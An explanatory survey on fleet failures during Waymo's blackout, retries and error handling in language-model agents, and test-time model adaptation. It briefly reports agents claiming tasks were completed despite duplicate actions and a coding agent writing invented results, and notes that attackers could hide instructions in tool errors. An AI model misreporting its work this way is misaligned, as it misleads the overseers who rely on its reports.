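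The hotline had performed badly before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. In December, the mayor again contacted the company directly, texting its co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). After 8:24 p.m., he was still asking whether the cars were completely off the roads.

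The two counts of cars moved by first responders may measure different things. Waymo counts cars that first responders took out of automatic driving and moved by hand. The city counts incidents in which first responders recorded that they had relocated a car. Firefighters first try hand signals and then the car's external speaker, so the city's count may include cars that moved without anyone driving them. The period the city counted also ends an hour later. Neither filing lists every case, so outsiders can't match the two counts.

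Waymo and the city both have a stake in the CPUC's current rulemaking. Waymo argues that the blackout raises no issue the rulemaking needs to address, while the city wants stricter rules. The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout, but it also believes its records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work. The best evidence is the individual events with recorded times. The fire crew's encounter at 2:20 p.m. happened well before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote agents probably can't explain every obstruction.

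### How the queue grows

Remote assistance is a shared resource, so the wait for one car depends on how many others are asking. Suppose, with invented rates, that the fleet sends 12 requests a minute and the remote agents can answer 10. The backlog then grows by two requests a minute:

backlog after t minutes = (12 − 10) × t

waiting time for a new request = backlog / 10

After 10 minutes, 20 requests are waiting, and a new one takes two minutes to reach an agent. From then on, every new request leads to a stop long enough to meet the CPUC's definition. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and Waymo's suspension of service, 110 requests are waiting and a new one takes 11 minutes. With nine requests a minute, the same agents would keep up and most cars would wait only briefly, but a third more requests would be enough to leave cars blocking streets.

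The backlog also remains after the surge ends. If requests fall to five a minute once the service stops taking passengers, the agents reduce the backlog by five a minute and need another 22 minutes to clear it. This could partly explain why the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service.

In the real queue, a car that is already waiting usually has no reason to send a second request, which limits the backlog. But a stationary car can block others, which may then need help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that day. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to proceed while the one in front of it is still waiting. A car in front of an ambulance should also not have to wait behind 110 others. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of agents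 alone.

### Why a test of one car would miss this

An engineer who tests one car at one dark signal would probably see it stop, ask for confirmation, receive an answer within seconds and drive on. If 3,000 such tests on different days produced no failures, the rule of three would give the 0.1% bound, but only for outages that affect one car at a time. In a blackout, hundreds of cars encounter the same fault in the same hour, so their requests for confirmation are not independent. In the fallback formula, the probability that the backup fails rises with the number of cars that need it.

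A useful test would therefore inject the fault into the whole fleet. Without putting any cars on the road, engineers could simulate an ordinary Saturday evening, switch off a third of the city's traffic lights, and send the simulated cars' requests for help to the real remote agents or to a model of how fast they work. The test should measure the average and longest waits, and how quickly the agents find a car that is blocking an emergency vehicle.

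The fault model should also include the loss of other shared services, such as the mobile network. If a blackout or an earthquake disabled that network, the cars might get no remote help, a possibility Smith raised before Waymo had explained the backlog. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations.

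### Waymo's changes and the later evidence

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo director told the March hearing that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals during a region-wide outage. The company also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing urgent problems.

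Reducing the number of requests is probably the most effective of these measures. In the example above, a cut from 12 requests a minute to nine would keep a backlog from growing without adding agents. But it also removes a check, and whether that makes intersections more dangerous depends on how often an agent would have told a car not to go. The change also addresses only dark signals, while a flood or an earthquake could cause a surge of other requests. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet, or when it would expand its capacity to respond.

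Later incidents in San Francisco give only indirect evidence, because they involved different faults. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge during holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. Here too, one cause affected many cars at once. A remote agent can't free a car with an empty battery, so the shared resource here was the recovery crews.

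On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had reduced its fleet in response to the forecast before it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It acted more cautiously than in the blackout, when it kept the service running for almost an hour after the surge began. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. A storm gives more warning than a substation fire, so the earlier reduction doesn't show that Waymo could react as quickly to another blackout.

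Waymo's fleet has also grown, from more than 2,500 cars at the time of the Reuters report to more than 4,000 later, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. The summary also reports that San Francisco's emergency department records dozens of Waymo incidents a month. If the same share of cars requests help, a larger fleet produces a larger surge, and each agent has more requests to handle unless the number of agents grows too.

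### What regulators have required

Regulators have so far mostly asked Waymo to describe its procedures. On 1 May 2026, CPUC staff requested more information on how the company protects riders during operational disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, its measures for limiting disruptions and its messages to riders. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that on 14 August the staff found the reply adequate and approved an expansion to more of California. They based the approval on a complete written safety plan rather than on a test of whether the plan works.

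San Diego's transit operator had objected to the expansion, citing the blackout and the risk that stalled cars could block trolley tracks. CPUC staff ruled that the objection was outside their review because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The DMV had told Reuters after the blackout that it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety and responsiveness. Such rules would need to cover how many agents are available in a surge, since even excellent agents can't prevent a backlog if there are too few.

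San Francisco has asked for requirements closer to a fleet-wide test. It wants companies to write emergency plans sized to their fleets, update them as the fleets grow, and test them with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. It also wants the number, duration and location of long stops, which would show how long Waymo's cars actually waited. The August approval requires none of these, and the CPUC is considering wider rules for robotaxis in a separate proceeding.

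## Retries, error messages and substitute models in language-model agents

When a tool fails, an agent can repeat the call, try another tool, hand the task to another model or report the problem. The choice is hardest when the tool has completed the action but the agent hasn't received the reply.

### A payment with a lost reply

Suppose an agent asks a payment tool to charge a customer 50 euros. The tool makes the charge, but the network loses the reply, and the agent receives only a timeout. The agent would receive the same timeout if the request had never arrived or if the tool were still working on it. The table shows how many times the customer is charged in each case.

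| Agent's next step | Request never arrived | Charged, reply lost | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check the account and repeat if no charge appears | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repeat with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is a unique label that the agent attaches to the original request and to every repeat. The payment service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of charging the customer again. The original request must include the key, because otherwise the service can't match the repeat to it.

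Checking the account before retrying can't rule out a double payment while the first charge is still in progress, because the account looks the same as if the request had never arrived. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checks alone can't prevent double payments unless the agent knows how long a request can take. For example, an agent that resends any payment that hasn't appeared within ten minutes will pay twice if the original takes eleven.

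Li also tested nine models in 25,930 episodes with simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets, and counted duplicate actions using a ledger that the agents couldn't see. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked before repeating an action. When a reply was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for two weaker models. But when the original request was still in progress, the six leading models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. These rates may be optimistic, because every task told the agent to perform each action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates after faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%.

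Waiting before the check works if the delay is short and known. When requests took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to the right number of actions in 99% of episodes. When they took from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait led to the right number in only 84%.

Offering keys on every tool reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the original request or created a new one for the retry. The billing tool had accepted keys from the start, and the leading models attached a key in 98% of cases without being told to. Most of the duplicates in the main test were therefore emails, tickets and software deployments rather than charges. Payments are probably among the safer actions, as long as the real payment service accepts keys.

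Asking a person also helped. When a tool offered no way to check, the leading models asked a simulated operator in 87% of episodes. They duplicated the action in 13% of episodes, compared with about 30% when they could check. The simulated operator always knew the truth, but a real operator might not. Agents rarely noticed their own duplicates and reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that contained one.

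### Preventing a duplicate without learning the outcome

In November 2026, Xu tested a program that carries out agents' tool calls by injecting ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after an action, lost replies, replayed requests and failed writes to a log (*Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, 2026). The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and moving a case to a new status. Before the trials, two models, recorded as GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had supplied 96 responses to 24 cases. Xu replayed these responses in 7,513 trials on Windows and again on Linux. No model ran during the trials, so the study tests the software around a model and not the model's judgment.

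The full version of the program records each action in a ledger before sending it and attaches a key that the receiving system honours. After a fault, it checks with the receiving system whether the action took place, a step called reconciliation. The table shows the Linux results after a lost or delayed reply, with 100 trials per version.

| Version | Repeated actions | Outcome unknown | Eventually succeeded |
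|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler versions | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The simpler versions caused no repeats in 34 trials, all of which moved a case to a new status. The receiving system rejected the repeated request because the case had already left its old status. A payment service would give the same protection if it refused to charge for an invoice already marked as paid.

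Preventing a duplicate isn't enough, as the version without reconciliation shows. The key stops the receiving system from acting twice, but the agent's own record still lists the action as unfinished. In the payment example, the customer has paid once, but the agent can't determine from its record whether to send the goods or a reminder. It can look up the payment, or repeat the request with the same key if the service returns the original result, as Li's simulated billing tool does. To repeat the request, the agent must still have the key after a crash, which is one reason to keep a ledger. When Xu removed the ledger and three related functions, the program recovered in 200 of 300 trials instead of all 300.

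Because of the protection, the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made writes to the evidence log fail, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it required evidence to mark an action as complete.

The perfect scores in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The lost-reply trials reused 12 cases with 21 distinct actions, so they were far from 100 independent tests. Xu designed these trials after seeing the first results, because the original run had provided no way to confirm that the fault had taken effect. Xu built both the program and the receiving system, and the simpler versions were designed without a way to recover.

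### When retries work

Suppose a tool fails on 10% of calls and the failures are independent. Three attempts then all fail with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A permanent fault, such as a deleted account, defeats every retry. Many tools have both kinds of fault. If 2% of tasks meet a permanent fault and each attempt at the others has an 8% chance of failing, a single attempt still fails about 10% of the time. Three attempts all fail with a probability of

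0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08³ = 0.0205

This is about 2%, or 20 times the figure for independent failures, and further retries can't reduce it below the 2% of permanent faults.

Even transient failures are often correlated. A server that is overloaded for a minute will probably reject three requests sent within one second, so it helps to wait longer after each failed attempt. Many agents retrying at once can also prolong the overload, much as requests for help did during Waymo's blackout.

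When several layers of software each retry a failed request, the number of calls multiplies. If a network library, an agent framework and the model each try three times, one request can lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If each layer makes three retries after its initial attempt, the total is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Such layers are common. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, and that the LangChain framework has a retry function.

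If a payment request has no key, each of those calls could make another charge. In Li's tests, a network client that silently retried failed requests reduced the share of episodes with exactly the right actions from 72% to 50%. The client had often duplicated the action before the model saw any error. It is safer to let only one layer retry, and only if the call just reads data or carries a key.

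### Choosing between a retry, another tool and stopping

An agent can only respond well to a fault if it recognises what kind it is. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested this on nine models with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. They ran each task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, for 2,000 test cases per model. An agent counts as recovering if it retries after a transient fault, switches to an equivalent tool after a permanent one, or stops when no such tool exists. The scoring in the MCP-Injector experiment, by contrast, gives no credit for an honest stop.

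The table shows the average recovery rate when the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail.

| What the tool returns | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81% | 38% |
| A well-formed but wrong result | 28% | 18% |

A wrong result might be a negative number of items in stock. Without the warning, models usually accepted such results. Of the tasks with a transient wrong result, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% without the warning and 43% when the prompt included it. The warning was only a few sentences long. Without faults, the model completed roughly 70% of the tasks.

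Agents recovered best when a failed tool had a direct substitute. They did worse in tasks without alternatives, where the right response to a permanent fault was to stop. They also did worse in long tasks with many branches, where they wasted more calls.

Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that replanning is a separate ability that scaling does little to improve. This is plausible, but the trend is uncertain because the six models come from several developers and differ in more than size.

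The ranking may also be biased, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the tasks and took the top two places. ToolMaze also doesn't track whether an action that appeared to fail took effect anyway, which is a more serious limitation for payments. An agent can earn full credit for retrying a payment after a timeout, even when the retry would charge a real customer twice.

### Delivering the same error in different ways

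Where an error appears in the conversation also affects what the agent does next. The framework normally returns the error as the tool's reply. Woo and colleagues moved it elsewhere and compared five forms of delivery on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The forms differed in whether the failed call stayed in the conversation, where a note about the error appeared, and whether the note advised the model to repeat the call, correct it or stop.

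When errors were delivered in the usual way, five of the first six models retried a call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. When the team put the error in a note in the user's message instead, those five almost always responded correctly.

Moving the error had a serious side effect when the team also deleted the failed call from the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B stopped after an unrecoverable error in 95% of cases when the error was delivered the usual way, but in only 2% after the deletion. When the team kept the failed call and added the note as a new user message, the model stopped in 100% of cases. Excluding the two Llama models that had this problem, keeping or deleting the call made almost no difference on average.

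The team then built the best form into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze tasks with error messages, this change raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks with visible and silent faults.

The software had to infer the type of error from the message text, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's error messages. A version that received the exact type of fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it placed the advice in the tool's reply, which had worked less well in the earlier tests. Accurate information about the fault therefore seems to matter more than where the advice appears. A tool's developer often has this information and could include it in every error message.

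The team also ran a coding agent on six tasks with each of two models while a data service refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note, but in only 7 of 12 without it. In the other 5, it wrote a file of invented results. The sample is small, but the benefit is important because an invented result is harder to notice than a missing one.

The advice told the models what to do, so these tests mainly measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose a fault. The models always chose the most likely next word, whereas many deployed models choose with some randomness. For transient errors, the note said that a retry "is expected to succeed", which is dangerous advice when the reply to a payment is lost, because the payment may already have gone through. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend limiting this advice to calls that are safe to repeat.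 They also warn that text from a tool may carry more authority when it appears in a user message, which an attacker could exploit by hiding instructions in an error.

### A second model as a backup

If one model fails at a task, the framework can pass the task to another. The benefit depends on how often the second model fails at tasks the first has failed. If each model fails on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of tasks. If the second model fails on half of the tasks the first one fails, both fail on 5%.

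*Names Can Hurt* (2026) studies coding models that invent the names of software packages, which attackers can then register. It tested Llama 3.3 70B as a backup for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the backup succeeded on only 14 of the 85 cases where the smaller model had failed. It failed on the other 71 (84%, far more than one half), often with the same invented names. At that rate, the joint failure rate in the example would be 8.4%, hardly better than with a single model. The two models belong to the same family and the prompts were adversarial, so an unrelated backup on ordinary tasks would probably do better.

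Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the team accounted for shared developers. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

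The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the joint failure rate. The figure matters more when a system compares answers, because two models that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the system had no way to tell which one.

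*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites work by Knight and Leveson, from long before language models, showing that independently written versions of a program can still fail together.

A backup model that writes differently from the main model may be slightly less likely to make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing each pair's answers to open-ended questions together, since texts that share many patterns compress better as a pair. On ten other benchmarks, the least similar pairs had about half as much shared error beyond chance as the most similar ones. However, the rank correlation between dissimilarity and shared error was only −0.22, so the measure is a weak guide to any particular pair. Running the backup on the main model's past failures and counting how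 many it solves would be more reliable.

A backup model is probably most useful during an outage, because another company's servers are likely still running. But the framework still has to detect the fault. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that use several model providers, warns that the most dangerous failures return the normal success code with a corrupted answer, so a switch that checks only for error codes never activates. It also describes how simple programs for switching providers can set off a flood of retries.

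Switching models mid-task can bring back the duplicate payment. If the original model's request timed out and the backup model creates a new key, the payment service treats the backup's request as a new payment. The framework should create and store the key, as Li recommends for retries, so the key stays the same whichever model sends the request.

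## Models that adapt or diagnose themselves after deployment

Self-healing changes the original model, unlike a retry or a switch to a substitute model. Test-time adaptation updates the model on each batch of incoming data, whatever the cause of the problem. In a newer approach, self-healing machine learning, the system first looks for the cause, then chooses a repair and tests it.

### How Tent adapts a model without labels

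A car with a muddy lens collects thousands of new images every few minutes, but nobody labels them, so any update has to rely on the model's own predictions. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, use the entropy of those predictions, which measures how undecided the model is:

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, entropy ranges from zero, when the model is certain, to 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when it gives each class 50%. Tent adjusts the model to lower the entropy, because confident predictions on corrupted images were more often correct and entropy was higher when the corruption was stronger.

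Tent changes less than 1% of the parameters, all of them in the normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network within a steady range. Such a layer computes

output = γ × (input − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's inputs, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the model learned in training. Tent handles each batch of images in three steps:

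1. It recalculates μ and σ from the new batch instead of using the values from training.
2. The model makes its predictions.
3. Tent calculates how the entropy would respond to a small change in each γ and β, and moves each of them slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The new γ and β take effect with the next batch. All other weights stay fixed.

Much of the benefit can come from the first step, recalculating μ and σ. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial noise, blur and other damage, this step cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and lowering the entropy cut it further to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, which applies similar damage to photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, the error rate was 49.9% with the recalculation alone and 44.0% with Tent. But on one large shift, from training on handwritten digits to reading photographed house numbers, Tent raised the model's error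 rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### How rising confidence leads to collapse

Suppose a model gives "truck" 60% and "bus" 40% for a vehicle in fog. Raising the probability of "truck" to 99% cuts the entropy from 0.67 to 0.06 nats, whether or not the vehicle is a truck. If it is a bus, the usual training loss (−ln of the probability of the correct class) rises from 0.92 to 4.6. Tent can't detect the increase, because calculating that loss requires the correct answer.

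One such mistake does little harm, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a consistent bias is more dangerous. If fog makes the model choose "truck" slightly too often, lowering the entropy strengthens that choice. Every later image passes through the same γ and β, so the model labels more images "truck", and the next updates make it more confident about those as well. In the extreme case, it labels every image "truck" with complete certainty. Its entropy is then zero, the best possible value, but with 1,000 equally common classes it is right about only one image in a thousand.

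Wang and colleagues point out that minimising entropy has this trivial solution for a single image, and they try to prevent it by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch. This makes the solution harder to reach in a short test but doesn't rule it out, since the shared parameters can still drift towards giving every image in the batch the same answer.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, call a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model left unchanged. They found that the adapted weights kept growing during a long run but became extremely large only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size would be a poor warning sign.

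### RDumb: a long test and a simple reset

Earlier tests of continuous adaptation used about 750,000 images, too few to reveal many collapses. Press and colleagues built the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark, which uses 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two kinds of damage, and from one image to the next, one fades while the other grows, much as fog might turn to rain.

The team also kept the difficulty constant, so that a fall in accuracy during a run points to the adaptation and not to harder images. They measured the accuracy of an unchanged ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on each combination of corruptions. They then built runs on which it would always score about 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Each level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change with three orderings of the corruptions. Even this benchmark is short compared with the life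 of a car, since 7.5 million images at 30 per second are less than three days of video from one camera.

The table shows the average accuracy of ResNet-50 with some of the methods.

| Method | How it works | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ only | First step of Tent | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | Lowers the entropy | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
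| CoTTA | Learns from an averaged copy of itself and restores 0.1% of the weights at each step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | Lowers the entropy but skips uncertain or repetitive predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | ETA with a full reset every 1,000 batches | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent, CoTTA and three other methods collapsed at all three levels. ETA collapsed at two, although it had seemed stable on the older benchmark, with an accuracy of 43.8%. EATA stayed more accurate than the unchanged model with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, it scored 38.5% at the medium level, below the unchanged model's 42.0%. Recalculating only μ and σ never caused a collapse in these tests, probably because nothing carries over from one batch to the next.

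RDumb, the team's own baseline, restores all the original weights at fixed intervals. It beat every other method in the table at every level. The resets do little harm because ETA adapts quickly. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches of 64 images, then declined more slowly than it had improved. With a reset every 1,000 batches, the model therefore spends only about a fifth of its time returning to its best accuracy.

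The team chose the reset interval using four kinds of corruption set aside for tuning. Accuracy on these was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 batches, 46.4% with one every 2,000, and 42.1% with one every 125, so resetting much too often did more harm than resetting somewhat late.

A reset limits how long an error can build up, but it doesn't guarantee that adaptation helps. With one small transformer at the hard level, RDumb scored 8.0% and the unchanged model 9.3%. At 30 images per second, the 1,000 batches between resets last about 36 minutes, a long time for a car to drive with a model that is getting worse.

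### Do newer methods beat both baselines?

A new method should beat both the unchanged model and a simple reset, and only a few do so reliably. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reran many recent methods on CCC and added a new one, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR). Several of these methods are add-ons to older ones such as EATA or ROID, a 2024 method that keeps mixing some of the original weights back into the model.

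| Method with ResNet-50 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| PALM (2025) | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| EATA with COME (2025) | 46.7% | 36.6% | 0.8% |
| ROID (2024) | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with a reset every 1,000 batches | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA (2025) | 50.9% | 40.9% | 13.7% |
| ROID with ASR (2026) | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

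Even without resets, ROID beats the original RDumb, but only slightly at the easy and medium levels. ReservoirTTA is on average no better than ROID with fixed resets. Only ASR has a clear lead, mostly at the hard level. With a vision transformer, a 2025 method called REM beat ASR by more than four points at the easy and medium levels but collapsed at the hard level, where it scored 11.0%, below the unchanged model's 14.8%.

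ASR resets the model only when it detects signs of collapse. For each batch, it averages the model's outputs and measures how strongly they concentrate on a few classes. If the concentration rises above its running average, ASR restores the original weights in some layers, starting with those nearest the output, where the damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The larger the excess, the more layers it restores. It also pulls previously important parameters back towards their earlier values, so that a reset doesn't erase everything useful.

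Monitoring the concentration requires no labels, but a real change in the scene can look like a collapse. For example, when a car turns onto a motorway, most of the objects around it are suddenly cars and trucks. Lim and colleagues argue that an unnecessary reset does little harm, and in one of their tests extra resets improved accuracy. The running average also adapts if the unusual mix of objects persists.

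Fixed resets depend more on lucky timing. When the duration of each corruption varied at random, adding fixed resets to ROID at the hard level lowered its accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adding ASR raised it to 21.6%. Real weather doesn't change on a schedule either, which is a good reason to use resets that respond to the model's condition. But the only evidence for ASR comes from its developers, who tuned its settings on a small part of the hard level, where its gain is largest.

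A different group, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), compared adaptation methods in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. The comparison covers CCC and four other image collections, each repeated 20 times, but leaves out ASR and ROID. With batches of 64 images, RDumb had the best average accuracy at 53.3%, ahead of EATA at 50.5% and the unchanged model at 36.4%. With batches of 10, RDumb fell to 46.2%, behind EATA and the team's best method. A car that must react quickly to each image may need small batches, so RDumb's lead may not carry over to driving.

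The two groups got different results for PeTTA, a 2024 method designed for long runs. Sójka and colleagues measured about 13% accuracy on CCC, below the unchanged model, while Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% at the medium level, above it. The unchanged model scored almost the same in both studies, so the difference probably comes from PeTTA's settings. A method whose stability depends on its settings is risky after deployment because there are no labels for tuning them.

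### Why averaging only delays a collapse

Many adaptation methods use a second copy of the model, called the teacher, to supply labels for the copy that learns, called the student. The teacher then follows the student slowly:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

The average over many steps is meant to be more reliable than the latest student. But the original model's direct share in the average shrinks with every step, to 37% (0.999^1000) after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. A CCC run with batches of 64 has about 117,000 steps. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students and their mistakes. It gives the student worse labels, and the worse student in turn makes the teacher worse.

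Sójka and colleagues broke this loop by never updating the teacher. They tested four methods on five benchmarks with two batch sizes, for 40 cases in all. Accuracy ended at least a point below that of the unchanged model in 21 cases with the usual averaged teacher, but in only three with the frozen one.

The frozen teacher also limits how much the student can learn. Using it lowered CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%. That drop favors the averaged teacher, but the ranking of teachers can change with the length of the test. In another experiment with CoTTA on ImageNet-C, a teacher that changed very slowly beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100. A 20-repetition test would therefore have favored the method that later failed, and no finite test can rule out a collapse soon after it ends.

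Average accuracy does not reflect the time a model spends calculating updates, so *Tempora* (2026) takes time into account when it compares nine adaptation methods with ordinary predictions. An average can also hide individual conditions in which adaptation lowers accuracy. Comparing each method with the unchanged model separately for each corruption, as *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) does for three methods, can reveal these conditions.

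### Diagnosing the cause first

Test-time adaptation learns from all incoming data, even when the data are faulty. Ordinary retraining can have the same problem. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a broken sensor that makes 80% of the labels in one batch meaningless. Retraining the model on that batch is worse than leaving it unchanged. The paper proposes a four-stage loop, which the table illustrates with the paper's example of a model that predicts diabetes.

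| Stage | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | How likely it is that performance has dropped | 0.95 |
| Diagnosis | A probability for each possible cause | 95% bad data, 3% a changed link between the inputs and diabetes, 2% overfitting |
| Adaptation | Candidate actions that suit these causes | Remove impossible values, such as ages over 200, and retrain; or add combinations of inputs to the model |
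| Testing | Estimated loss of each candidate | Removing the impossible values gives the lower loss |

The diagnosis determines which actions the system considers. Among these, it picks the action a with the lowest expected risk:

best action = the a that minimises E[loss(f_a(x), y)]

Here f_a is the model after action a, x is the input, y is the correct answer, and E is the average over the data that the model now receives. The system can't calculate this average exactly, so the testing stage estimates it from a sample.

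### A language model as the diagnostician

Engineers can rarely list every possible cause of failure in advance, so Rauba and colleagues built H-LLM, which uses a language model to suggest causes and repairs. A conventional statistical test monitors the data for changes. When it detects one, the software gives the language model a summary of the data before and after the change. The language model proposes several causes, and the software rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10 based on the evidence. In one case, the new data contained a negative insulin value, which is physically impossible, and the system concluded with a confidence of 10 that there were data entry errors.

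The language model then proposes actions in words, and a separate program translates them into operations on the data or the model. H-LLM tries each one on a sample collected after the change and keeps the best.

The main experiment in *Self-Healing Machine Learning* uses simulated diabetes data. The researchers changed the relationship between the inputs and the disease and, at the same moment, corrupted some values in three input columns. The table shows the model's accuracy afterward.

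| Method | 1% of values corrupted | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| New model trained on the new data | 77% | 69% | 61% |
| H-LLM | 95% | 90% | 70% |

One of H-LLM's proposals was to remove the records that looked corrupt and retrain on the rest. This worked very well when few values were corrupted, but its lead over plain retraining shrank from 18 points to 9 when a fifth of them were. The four standard methods it was compared with apparently used the corrupted data without cleaning it. A fairer comparison would be retraining after a simple check for impossible values, which needs no language model. The results show that cleaning the data helps, but not how much the diagnosis adds.

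In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied randomly chosen columns in five public datasets by a constant and withheld the latest labels. H-LLM detected the change and converted the values back. In one of the two settings, its accuracy on the poker data was 70%, compared with 49% for the best standard method, but on the airline data the difference was only 56% to 54%. This fault is unusually easy to repair because dividing by the constant restores the original values, whereas no conversion can recover the information lost when a sensor stops responding.

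### When the diagnosis or the test data are wrong

H-LLM was most accurate at diagnosing large, widespread corruption, so it is most likely to misjudge small faults. Some faults may not appear in its summary. For example, if a database error swaps the records of two patients, the mean, minimum and maximum of every column stay the same.

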